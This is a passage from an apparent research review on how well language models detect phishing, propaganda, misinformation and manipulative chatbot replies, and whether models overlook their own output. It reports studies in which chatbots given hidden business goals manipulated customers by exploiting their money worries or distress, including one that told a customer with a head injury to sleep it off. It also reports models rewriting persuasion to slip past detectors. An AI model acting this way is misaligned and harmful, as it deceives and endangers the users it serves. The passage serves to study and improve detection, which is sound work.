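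*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) shows how much results depend on the share of emails that are phishing. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 classified 88% to 95% of emails correctly in a set of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails. In a set where one email in ten was phishing, between 34% and 84% of the emails they flagged were actually phishing, depending on the model and the prompt. These figures are rough because the second set contained only 20 phishing emails, but a drop is expected because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when phishing is rarer.

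False alarms also depended on language. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of 170 safe emails in English and 30.6% when the same emails were translated into Bangla. It caught about as many phishing emails in both languages, eight of nine in English and all nine in Bangla.

Phishing that a model has written or rewritten is harder for some detectors to catch, but not all. Toth and colleagues found that Qwen was less accurate on rewritten emails than on the originals, while Gemini did as well or slightly better. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran ten existing phishing detectors on collections of human-written and model-written messages, and nine did worse on the model-written ones. But the collections differed in more than authorship, so other differences between the messages may explain part of this result.

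### What asking for suspicion does

The 2023 result suggested that models detect far more phishing when asked to look for it. Heiding and colleagues found the same in 2024 and concluded that asking whether an email was suspicious did not raise the false-positive rate. But that comparison included only five legitimate emails, and one model, Mistral, raised many false alarms.

Litvak (2026) tested the effect on a much larger scale in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*. The study used email agents, which are models that handle someone's inbox and act on messages themselves. A developer gives such an agent a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions it receives before any email. Litvak ran eleven models with ten system prompts on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, for a total of 220,000 judgments. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt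 and 97% under another.

These are the averages across all eleven models for four of the prompts:

| System prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% | 36 points |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% | 40 points |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% | 34 points |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% | 19 points |

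With the security-first prompt, the models caught 36 percentage points more of the phishing than with minimal instructions, but they also blocked 34 points more of the legitimate mail. On average, the prompt mostly made them more likely to flag any email and barely improved their ability to tell phishing from legitimate mail. The efficiency-first prompt made detection worse, as the models missed more phishing and blocked slightly more legitimate mail.

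A more specific instruction helped much more. When the prompt told models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. The model evidently had abilities that the vaguer prompts didn't bring out. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test, whereas in real mail, colleagues often send links to shared documents and video calls on other companies' sites. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails of that kind.

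Adding guidance to a prompt can make detection worse. In experiments by Hasan and colleagues, a prompt that listed five warning signs, including urgency and bad grammar, produced an average F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.79 for one that only asked for a label. Litvak found that Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of the phishing on average but only 75.4% with narrow instructions about domains, apparently because it no longer used other clues.

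The legitimate emails in Litvak's study contain no urgent language and no requests to log in or verify anything. They exclude the harmless emails that are hardest to distinguish from phishing, such as a real payroll notice with a deadline, so the false-positive rates in an office could be even higher.

Mistakes matter more when an agent can open links and enter passwords than when a model only labels messages. In 1Password's tests of agents, every model committed at least one critical failure, such as leaking a password. The company's guide to thinking about threats cut the total number of critical failures from 65 to 2, a much larger benefit than a change of threshold on a labeling test might suggest.

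### Personalized and adapted emails

Personal details can make phishing harder for people to spot. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five older models write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Rather than send the emails, they had 70 volunteers rate how suspicious a sample of either these emails or real phishing emails seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The real phishing averaged 4.44 and the models' emails 2.75. The volunteers who saw the models' emails found them slightly less suspicious than harmless emails, which they gave an average of 3.11.

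In some respects, the study probably overstates how well such emails would work. The volunteers saw screenshots without links, and they were not the people the emails targeted, so they couldn't notice that a supposed friend or event didn't exist. The harmless emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have looked odd to readers today. But a real target might trust an accurate mention of last week's trip more than a stranger would.

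The study's defenses screen the request before a model writes anything, so they don't show whether a model would flag the finished emails. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all 301 personalized emails that models had written, so personalization alone was not enough to evade it. But it could see the senders' addresses, and nobody had designed those emails to get past it.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, October 2026) reported that six email agents caught all the phishing from public collections, but several missed most of the emails adapted to the agents. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did comparatively well on the adapted emails.

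An agent's success at detecting phishing in public email collections is weak evidence that it is safe against a determined attacker. Most of the widely used collections date from before 2010, according to Toth and colleagues. Models may also have seen some of these emails in training, as Heiding and colleagues warned about their own test.

### Do models overlook phishing they wrote themselves?

None of these studies isolates how well a model detects its own phishing. The 2024 experiment comes closest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each judged emails from both of them. Claude caught all 101 emails it had written, some of which people had edited, and all 200 from other models. It is therefore unlikely to be much worse at detecting its own phishing, at least for emails of this kind. The calculation used for false alarms puts its true miss rate on its own emails at no more than about 3%,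 but that assumes the emails are independent, and these all came from similar prompts. Because Claude caught every email, the experiment also can't show whether it is slightly better or worse at detecting its own.

Another hint comes from Hasan and colleagues, who took phishing emails that all three of their models had usually caught and had GPT-4o reword them in polished business language. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of the 189 rewordings, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none. So GPT-4o did better than Claude on text GPT-4o had written. But the models that missed fewer rewordings also wrongly flagged more safe English emails, with false-positive rates of 24.1% for Grok-3, 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude. How readily each model flags emails can therefore explain the differences in miss rates without any effect of authorship.

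Litvak's data cannot separate the effect of judging one's own writing from a model's general ability as a judge, because one model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote all the phishing emails. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eleven judges. Averaged over six prompts, it caught 61.5% of the phishing, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.2, which could suggest a blind spot for its own writing. But it blocked only 11.1% of the legitimate mail, while GPT-5.2 blocked 51.7%. Subtracting false-positive rates from detection rates puts Gemini 3 Flash first among the eleven models, which could suggest special insight into its own writing.

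The other studies do not test models on emails they wrote themselves. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues did not let any model rate its own emails, to keep the quality ratings free of bias. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the model that wrote the emails was not one of the six agents.

Even results for every pairing of writer and judge would need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. One detector, SecureNet, caught 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while another, based on XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Much of this difference came from the detectors' thresholds for flagging text as phishing, since both had a Matthews correlation coefficient of about 0.20, on a measure of overall accuracy where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification.

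But some detectors did suit some writers better than others. SecureNet's coefficient ranged from 0.19 to 0.64 across six writers, while the XGBoost detector's stayed between 0.15 and 0.23. These were dedicated phishing detectors, so the differences didn't come from a model recognizing or favoring its own work. If general models vary in the same way, one model's poor score on its own phishing could be just another bad match between writer and judge. Only a consistent pattern across many models would suggest that models judge their own phishing differently because it is their own.

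## Do models recognize persuasion and propaganda written by models?

Propaganda, meaning systematic persuasion that serves someone's agenda, can use true facts and openly name its author. A detector therefore has to judge how the text influences its reader, whereas a phishing email has a false sender or a fake link that a careful reader can check. Researchers have tested whether models overlook their own writing more directly with persuasive texts than with phishing. In one study, four models wrote persuasive texts, and each model judged the texts of all four, including its own.

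### Four ways to rewrite an argument

Persuaficial, a collection by Modzelewski and colleagues, contains about 65,000 model-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The texts are new versions of persuasive passages written by people. Those passages come from news articles in all six languages (the SemEval 2023 dataset), English posts on X by diplomats and officials (DIPROMATS), and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each produced four versions of every passage. The same four models then served as zero-shot judges.

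| Version | Instruction to the writer | Average change in English F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keep the meaning and the level of persuasion | −0.67% |
| Subtle rewrite | Make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect | −20.42% |
| Intensified rewrite | Make the persuasion stronger | +5.33% |
| Open-ended | Write a short persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary | +9.75% |

The changes are relative to the judges' F1 scores on the human originals. The pattern is the same in the other five languages. Detection depended on the instruction given to the writer. Model authorship alone made little difference, since paraphrases were about as easy to detect as the originals.

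The wording of the texts may explain this. Open-ended texts contained many more commands than the originals, and intensified texts contained more comparatives and superlatives. Subtle rewrites used "might" more often and relied on plain statements. A model that is free to write persuasively apparently overdoes it, which makes the persuasion easier for the judges to recognize.

A subtle rewrite might also be hard to detect because the persuasion is gone. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and for about 98% of them, both agreed that the text was persuasive and followed its instruction. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the figure isn't specific to subtle rewrites, and the annotators could see the writer's instructions. Since persuasion includes honest argument, a text could pass the check without being manipulative.

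### Hits and false alarms behind the scores

The published F1 scores contain enough information to separate hits from false alarms. Each English test has 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts. If a judge flags H of the persuasive texts and A of the others, then

F1 = 2H / (H + A + 500)

The non-persuasive texts were the same in every test, so A is fixed for a given judge and dataset. On the open-ended news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.8969 for three of the four writers. Identical scores to four decimals suggest that it flagged all 500 texts each time, which gives A = 115. With that value, its scores on the human originals and the subtle rewrites all correspond to whole numbers of hits, as they should. The same method works for the other judges. These are the results for English news, as this reference's own calculation:

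| Judge | Non-persuasive texts flagged | Human originals flagged | Subtle rewrites flagged | Open-ended texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% | 100% |

The 20% drop for subtle rewrites is worse than it sounds. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged human-written persuasion 49 percentage points more often than non-persuasive text, but it flagged subtle rewrites only 8 points more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems much more robust, but it also flagged nearly half of the non-persuasive texts.

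The rise for open-ended texts is also hard to interpret because the scores hit a ceiling. Gemini 2.0 Flash found every open-ended text, but its false alarms limited its F1 score to 0.81.

On ChangeMyView the judges could hardly separate the two groups. They flagged 81% to 98% of the persuasive originals and 80% to 95% of the texts labeled non-persuasive. Their F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.67 were no better than the 0.67 they would have scored by flagging every text. The labels may be the reason, since everyone in those conversations is arguing and many of the "non-persuasive" texts are probably attempts at persuasion that failed.

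### Do models overlook their own persuasion?

Modzelewski and colleagues don't calculate an own-output effect, but their appendix gives the score of every judge on every writer's texts. The calculation here is again this reference's own. It uses subtle rewrites, because judges miss enough of them for a difference to show. These are the F1 scores for English news, with each model's score on its own text in bold:

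| Judge | GPT's texts | Llama's texts | Gemma's texts | Gemini's texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | **0.384** | 0.441 | 0.345 | 0.443 | 0.403 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.444 | **0.481** | 0.412 | 0.494 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.621 | 0.675 | **0.624** | 0.661 | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.620 | **0.679** | 0.652 |
| Average | 0.523 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.569 | 0.540 |

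A single row can't show whether a model judges its own writing unusually well or badly, because some models' texts are harder to judge than others. Gemini scored 0.679 on its own texts and averaged 0.643 on the others', but GPT and Llama also did best on Gemini's texts, so those texts were easier. GPT scored 0.384 on its own texts, below its average of 0.410 on the others', but its texts were harder than average for every judge.

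The full square removes both distortions. Each model appears once as a judge and once as a writer in the four bold cells, and three times in each role in the other twelve. The two groups therefore have the same mix of strict and lenient judges, and of writers whose text is easy or hard to recognize. If those differences simply add up, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels them and leaves the own-output effect.

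| Source of the texts | Own text | Other models' text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval (news) | 0.542 | 0.539 | +0.003 |
| DIPROMATS | 0.592 | 0.592 | +0.001 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.572 | 0.578 | −0.006 |

There is no appreciable own-output effect in any of the three. If the variation not explained by the row and column averages is treated as random noise, the 95% margins are about ±0.02, ±0.03 and ±0.01, so an effect of a few hundredths could go undetected. For comparison, subtle rewriting lowered the average score on news by 0.21. Converting the scores to detection rates gives a similar result, with differences of +0.6, −0.3 and −1.1 percentage points.

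On the German, French, Italian and Polish news texts, the models did very slightly better on their own writing, with differences of +0.006 to +0.014. Part of this probably comes from Gemma, which wrote the hardest texts in all four languages and was also one of the two judges whose performance dropped least on hard texts. That combination raises a bold cell even if authorship has no effect. A blind spot for one's own text would push the differences in the negative direction.

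*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) studied the related task of telling AI-written text from human text, and likewise found that models were not consistently better or worse at detecting their own output. Whether models rate their own writing too highly is a separate question, since a model can prefer a text and still label it as persuasion.

All four models may still miss the same subtle texts, and some of those texts may be impossible for any detector to catch if the rewriting makes persuasive and ordinary prose nearly identical.

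### Weaknesses of the experiment

None of the non-persuasive texts came from models, so the judges could have used machine-sounding prose to identify the persuasive ones. The paraphrases are a partial check on this. They were also machine-written, and the judges found them no easier than the originals, so machine style can't have helped the judges much if they used it as a clue.

The missing texts matter more for the own-output comparison, which measures how often judges detect their own persuasive writing but not how often they wrongly flag their own non-persuasive writing. A judge might flag its own persuasive writing at the normal rate but also flag its own non-persuasive writing unusually often. Having the models paraphrase the 500 non-persuasive texts as well would have shown whether this happens, with little extra work.

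The prompt told the judges to be very conservative and to answer "No" when unsure. This probably made them miss some subtle texts, since those are the hardest to be sure about. But the judges still flagged 23% to 46% of non-persuasive news, so they weren't very cautious in practice. The prompt was also the same for every text, so it can't explain on its own why the judges did worse on subtle rewrites than on paraphrases. Asking for probabilities would have shown when a judge suspected a text but still answered "No".

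The four models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be better at judging subtle persuasion, and they may also be better at writing it. Tests of newer models on related tasks have had mixed results.

### Propaganda techniques

Propaganda researchers often try to identify the techniques a text uses, such as name-calling, loaded language (emotionally charged words) or flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride). *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on finding six techniques in news articles written by people. GPT-4 did best of the three, with an average F1 score of 0.16, but a trained system based on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, had scored 0.67.

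The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The trained system's score appears to come from a contest in which the organizers had already marked the propagandistic phrases, and systems only had to name the technique. An older trained system that had to find the phrases itself scored 0.14, slightly less than GPT-4. The labels are also unreliable. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was only 0.24 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

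The gap disappears when the task is easier to state. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave models whole articles from that contest and asked which of 14 techniques appeared anywhere in each one. Gemini Flash 2.5, given only instructions, scored 0.636, while the best fine-tuned detector scored 0.632.

Gemini Flash 2.5 had an F1 score of 0.94 on loaded language and 0.82 on name-calling, but 0.29 on false either-or choices and 0.18 on bandwagon appeals ("everybody is doing it"). At least part of this gap may reflect how common the techniques are rather than how crude or clever they are, because F1 also depends on frequency and loaded language is the most common technique in these articles. A detector that always answered "yes" would score 0.95 on a technique found in 90% of articles and 0.18 on one found in 10%.

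Detecting propaganda is still not easy for newer models. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a sentence or post contained any propaganda technique. Scores are the average of the F1 scores for propaganda and ordinary text, and random guessing gets about 0.5.

| Detector | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | 0.673 | 0.505 |
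| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on both languages | 0.735 | 0.763 |

Without any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did as well in English as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zero-shot judges have to guess what the annotators counted as propaganda, and this is more likely to be the main obstacle than a lack of general ability. If general ability were the main obstacle, the newer model should be far ahead.

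People wrote all of these articles. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) tested detection of propaganda written by models. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 statements from news articles and asked for a propaganda article and an ordinary article about each statement. They then ran a fine-tuned detector on the results.

| Writer | Propaganda flagged | Ordinary articles flagged |
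|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

Unlike in Persuaficial, models also wrote the harmless texts, so the detector can't have succeeded just by recognizing machine-written prose. Three experts who read 200 of Llama's articles agreed closely with the detector's verdicts. But the task was easy because the prompt openly asked for propaganda and the models produced plenty of it. GPT-4o used about three times as much flag-waving as human propagandists and four times as many appeals to fear. These articles are more like Persuaficial's open-ended texts, which zero-shot judges also caught, than its subtle rewrites.

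The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same statement, one propagandistic and one not, so that it would prefer to write the non-propagandistic kind. The most effective method reduced the share of its articles that the detector flagged as propaganda from 77% to 10%, even though the prompt still asked for propaganda. The number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8.

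A drop like this could also mean that the model had learned to write propaganda that the detector missed. To check, two annotators read 50 of the new articles. One judged 49 to be free of propaganda, and the other judged all 50 to be. So the model learned to act on the difference between propaganda and other writing. Nobody tested whether it also became better at identifying propaganda in other texts.

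Real campaigns may be closer to the overt texts than to the subtle ones. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that runs fake news sites. The articles were more negative than the mainstream press and quoted people about a third as often. Published articles on 50 of the 84 sites contained traces of the instructions to the model. One article included the model's own checklist, which listed condemning President Macron and speaking well of Putin as done.

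Investigators don't need a sophisticated detector to catch an operation this careless. But they can only study the campaigns they find, and they would be less likely to find one that used subtle rewriting well.

### Misinformation

The design of Persuaficial comes from an earlier experiment on misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims presented as fact. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, took false news stories by people and had ChatGPT paraphrase them, rewrite them in a more convincing and "serious, calm and informative" style, or expand their opening sentences into new stories. Ten crowdworkers and several models judged whether stories were factual. These are the detection rates for political stories:

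| Story | Crowdworkers | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 41% | 16% | 49% |
| Paraphrased | 38% | 10% | 42% |
| Rewritten | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Open-ended | 21% | 7% | 22% |

Open-ended stories were the hardest to detect here, while open-ended texts were the easiest in Persuaficial, probably because the instructions differed. A model told to write persuasively adds slogans and commands, while a model told to write "a piece of news" from a false sentence produces text that sounds like news. A judge that doesn't know the facts must then rely mostly on style, which can hide the falsehood.

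ChatGPT's detection rate did not consistently fall more than other models' rates on stories ChatGPT had written. On the open-ended stories, its rate was 54% lower than on human-written ones, compared with 55% lower for GPT-4 and 57% lower for the small model Llama 2 7B. On paraphrases, ChatGPT's rate fell the most, by 35% compared with 14% and 27% for the other two models. But it detected so few human-written stories that this drop amounts to about 15 stories out of 270.

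The model-written collection contained no true stories, so these detection rates come without false-positive rates.

Newer judges detect far more. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, built a set of 6,798 fake articles. GPT-5 mini wrote most of them, starting from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those that imitate a real article. These are the detection rates for articles that a model had revised one to three times, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash set to reason before answering:

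| How the writer made the article | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| Invented a story on a given topic | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| Imitated a real article | 12% | 64% | 75% |
| Invented a context for a claim | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| Made small changes to the facts | 2% | 52% | 66% |
| Put a true claim in the wrong context | 2% | 47% | 66% |

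GPT-4o, released in 2024, missed nearly all of the articles that mix truth and falsehood, while Gemini 3 Flash caught two thirds or more. Articles were harder to catch when the revision added true facts or a journalistic tone, and easier when it added invented experts and citations, perhaps because the judge could flag these as suspect.

Because this collection also contains only fakes, some of the improvement could come from newer models being more suspicious of everything, and the study's figures don't rule this out. Still, the newer models' rates differ by up to 40 percentage points between kinds of fake, so they were at least responding to the articles' content. The study doesn't test whether models judge their own output differently, because a third model, from the Qwen family, did the revising.

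*Can LLMs identify the Disinformation they create?* (Nichani, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that included the control Persuaficial lacks. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B rephrased true and false social media posts about COVID-19, then judged their own and each other's versions. The published F1 scores average 0.34 on a model's own text and 0.38 on the other model's, and the average was lower on a model's own text for both rephrasing instructions.

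Of these comparisons, this one looks most like models overlooking their own writing. But the test used only two models, so a quirk in how one particular judge responds to one particular writer would look the same. Llama also did poorly on everything, with an F1 score of 0.44 on the original human posts. Repeating the test with more and newer models, and with harmless text from each, would show whether the difference is real.

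## Can models tell when an assistant is manipulating its user?

A chatbot on a company's website can use what customers tell it about themselves to tailor its manipulation to each person. Someone who asks an airline about a refund may mention that money is tight, or that they are too anxious to think clearly. The company can also give the chatbot instructions that the customer never sees, so an outside checker has to judge the chatbot from the conversation alone. In November 2026 Jiang and colleagues published a large study of how often 15 models exploit what customers disclose and how well models detect this exploitation.

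### A goal set against the model's own advice

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, in 12 domains such as health, travel and housing. For each decision, they first asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, without giving it a business goal. They kept a decision for a model only if at least 12 answers clearly picked an option and at least 80% of those picked the same one. They then made the other option the company's goal. In the airline case, the model had recommended the $420 refund every time, so the goal was the $150 voucher. If the model now recommends the voucher, it does so because of the instruction, not because of its own opinion or indecision.

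Each customer message disclosed anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to talk to. A control message stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now," but was otherwise identical. The chatbot's instructions contained either no goal or a goal presented in one of four ways: stated plainly, stated with an order to hide it, described as company policy, or accompanied by an offer of points for success. There were two replies to every combination, for a total of 619,600.

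A reply *pushes* if it steers the customer toward the company's option. It *exploits* if any of its sentences turns the customer's disclosure into an argument or pressure for taking that option, deciding right away or no longer consulting anyone else. Sympathy alone doesn't count. An assistant can also use a control message this way, for example by telling a customer with plenty of money that they can easily afford the upgrade. The researchers therefore measured targeting as a difference in differences:

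τ = (E_goal,vulnerable − E_none,vulnerable) − (E_goal,control − E_none,control)

where E is the share of replies that exploit the disclosure, with or without a goal, for vulnerable or control messages. Suppose the goal raises this share from 2% to 30% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 19% for customers who are not. Then τ is 28 − 18, or 10 percentage points. That is the extra exploitation that falls on people because they disclosed a weakness.

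### How often assistants exploited a disclosure

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal. These are the shares of replies that did so:

| Model | No goal | Hidden goal | Plain goal | Points for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, pooled | 14% | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12% | 28% | 67% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2% | 10% | 31% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
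| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 8% | 49% | 88% | 83% |

Twelve of the models used distress or money worries to push the goal. Under a plain goal, τ for the open models was 10.4 points for money worries, 6.7 for distress, about zero for having nobody to talk to, and slightly negative for lack of knowledge. For the newest Gemini model, it was 21.6 points for money worries and 19.4 for distress. In one reply, Gemini-3.6-Flash, whose goal was to keep a customer with a head injury away from the emergency room, wrote that since the customer felt so overwhelmed, the best thing was to rest in a dark room and sleep it off.

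GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to sell a $120 seat selection, but it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it. Newer models are not consistently better or worse at resisting such instructions. The newest GPT model in the study hardly pushed at all, while the newest Gemini model was among the most exploitative.

A company can get a manipulative chatbot without asking for one. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), three older models wrote conversations between a chatbot and a customer or citizen. Human annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations when the models were instructed to manipulate, 75% when they were instructed only to persuade, and 10% when they were instructed to be helpful. Users may not notice the manipulation, since participants in an experiment cited by Jiang and colleagues still rated advisers with a hidden objective as helpful.

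### What the detectors caught

The hardest detection task in the study was separating exploitative pushes from other pushes, which are often ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were exploitative, and the researchers balanced the two halves so that detectors could not identify the exploitative replies from the customer's message alone. They trained the fine-tuned detectors on replies that open models wrote when given a plain goal, then tested them on replies from new scenarios, other forms of instruction and closed models.

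| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 52–53% | 54–55% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, zero-shot | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, zero-shot | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| Word and word-pair frequencies, trained | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned, reply only | 79.3% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned, message and reply | 83.0% | 90.6% |

DeBERTa is a small language model that can run on an ordinary computer. Even a detector that uses only word frequencies did slightly better than the best zero-shot judges. The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash judged only replies written under a plain goal.

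The judges did poorly either because they overlooked cues in the text or because they understood the question differently from whoever made the labels. Reluctance to flag replies doesn't explain GPT-5.4-mini's result. It gave each reply a likelihood from 0 to 100, so its AUROC would be high if it had spotted the exploitative ones. Missing context can't be the main problem either, because DeBERTa did much better from the reply alone.

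Reading the customer's message still helps a detector. The researchers swapped the disclosure in each message for its opposite and had the labeling models judge the reply again. The label flipped for thousands of pairs, so the same reply was labeled as exploiting one customer but not the other. On these pairs, a detector that reads only the reply can do no better than guess, while DeBERTa was right 96% of the time when it also read the message. Most of the swapped pairs looked unnatural, so DeBERTa could have learned to spot the mismatch, but it was also right 94% of the time on the swapped pairs that looked natural.

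The detector did worst with customers who were short of money, where mistakes matter most. In replies from open models, it missed 29% of the exploitation of these customers, compared with 10% for customers who said money was no issue. The researchers suggest this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles and so share most of their words.

Exploitation is also rarer in practice than in a balanced test. In a mix of replies written with no goal and replies written with a plain goal, 9% were exploitative pushes. The best fine-tuned detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct.

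### Do judges overlook their own family's manipulation?

GPT-5.4-mini did best on replies from GPT models, and Gemini-3.6-Flash did worst on replies from Gemini models. Together with the fine-tuned detector that read message and reply, these are their AUROC scores:

| Judge | Mistral | OLMo-2 | Qwen3 | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.8% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
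| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 61.3% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 59.7% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% |

Gemini-3.6-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and the three small zero-shot judges all did worst on Gemini replies. These replies were hard for general models, so Gemini-3.6-Flash's low score on them doesn't show that it is especially bad at recognizing its own family's manipulation. Comparing the four cells where GPT and Gemini judge themselves and each other controls for this difficulty. The two judges averaged 65.8% on their own families' replies and 64.7% on each other's, a difference small enough to be noise.

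The GPT replies came almost entirely from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, so the judge may not have written most of the replies it read, even though they came from the same model family. Testing whether models judge their own output differently would require separate scores for each writer and more models as both writers and judges.

The last row of the table is harder to explain away, because Gemini replies were the easiest for DeBERTa and the hardest for every zero-shot judge. The replies therefore contain learnable cues that general models from several companies fail to use. This looks more like a weakness that general models share than a difficulty each has with replies from its own family.

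### Why did the labelers do so much better?

Two general models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, labeled the replies sentence by sentence, and their labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. This makes it strange that newer general models barely beat guessing.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the replies. The two labelers agreed only moderately about exploitation (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the detection tests left out the replies they disagreed on. The 96% figure also leaves out 48 of the 300 human-checked replies, which the annotators disagreed on. A third of the 300 were a random sample, which probably included many easy replies that didn't push the user toward anything. But the zero-shot judges did poorly even though their test also left out disputed replies.

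Model size probably explains some of the rest. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are smaller models from the same families as the two labelers, and they performed close to chance. But GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash are newer than the labelers and probably at least as capable in general, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The labelers also knew the company's goal, but this matters little because every reply in the test pushes one option. It probably matters more that the judges were asked only one question about the whole reply. An exploitative reply may contain one bad sentence among several helpful ones, and a judge assessing the whole reply can easily overlook it.

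Other research shows how much the question matters. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had two small models write responses with or without one of ten "hidden intentions", such as secretly promoting a product, inventing a consensus or playing on emotions. A few of the ten, such as writing insecure code, go beyond manipulation as defined here. Judges got a description of the one tactic to look for, descriptions of all ten, or only a general question about manipulation. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, then the difference in points:

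| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one tactic | 88% / 10% / 78 | 82% / 11% / 71 | 78% / 10% / 68 |
| All ten tactics | 91% / 29% / 62 | 82% / 21% / 61 | 67% / 13% / 54 |
| General question | 80% / 19% / 61 | 73% / 10% / 63 | 48% / 3% / 45 |

Knowing the tactic helped all three models considerably. A list of all ten tactics helped only o3. The list made the two GPT models flag more manipulative and harmless responses alike, without making them better at telling the two apart. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1 but was only about as good with the general question, and worse when it knew the tactic. With the general question, Claude Opus 4 had the opposite problem from o3, missing only 2% of the manipulative responses but flagging 66% of the harmless ones.

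Splitting the task into steps can help too. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of 11 manipulation tactics appeared in each of 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 42% when it listed what each person said and did before inferring their attitudes and looking for manipulation. But 42% is still low, because half of the conversations contained no manipulation. If accuracy means getting a conversation entirely right, answering "none" every time would have scored about 50%.

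None of this shows how much of the gap in the customer-service study comes from checking sentence by sentence, because the judges there already had a fairly specific question. Researchers could settle this with an inexpensive experiment that gives GPT-5.4-mini the labelers' instructions and Qwen2.5-32B the judges' single question.

### When fine-tuned detectors win

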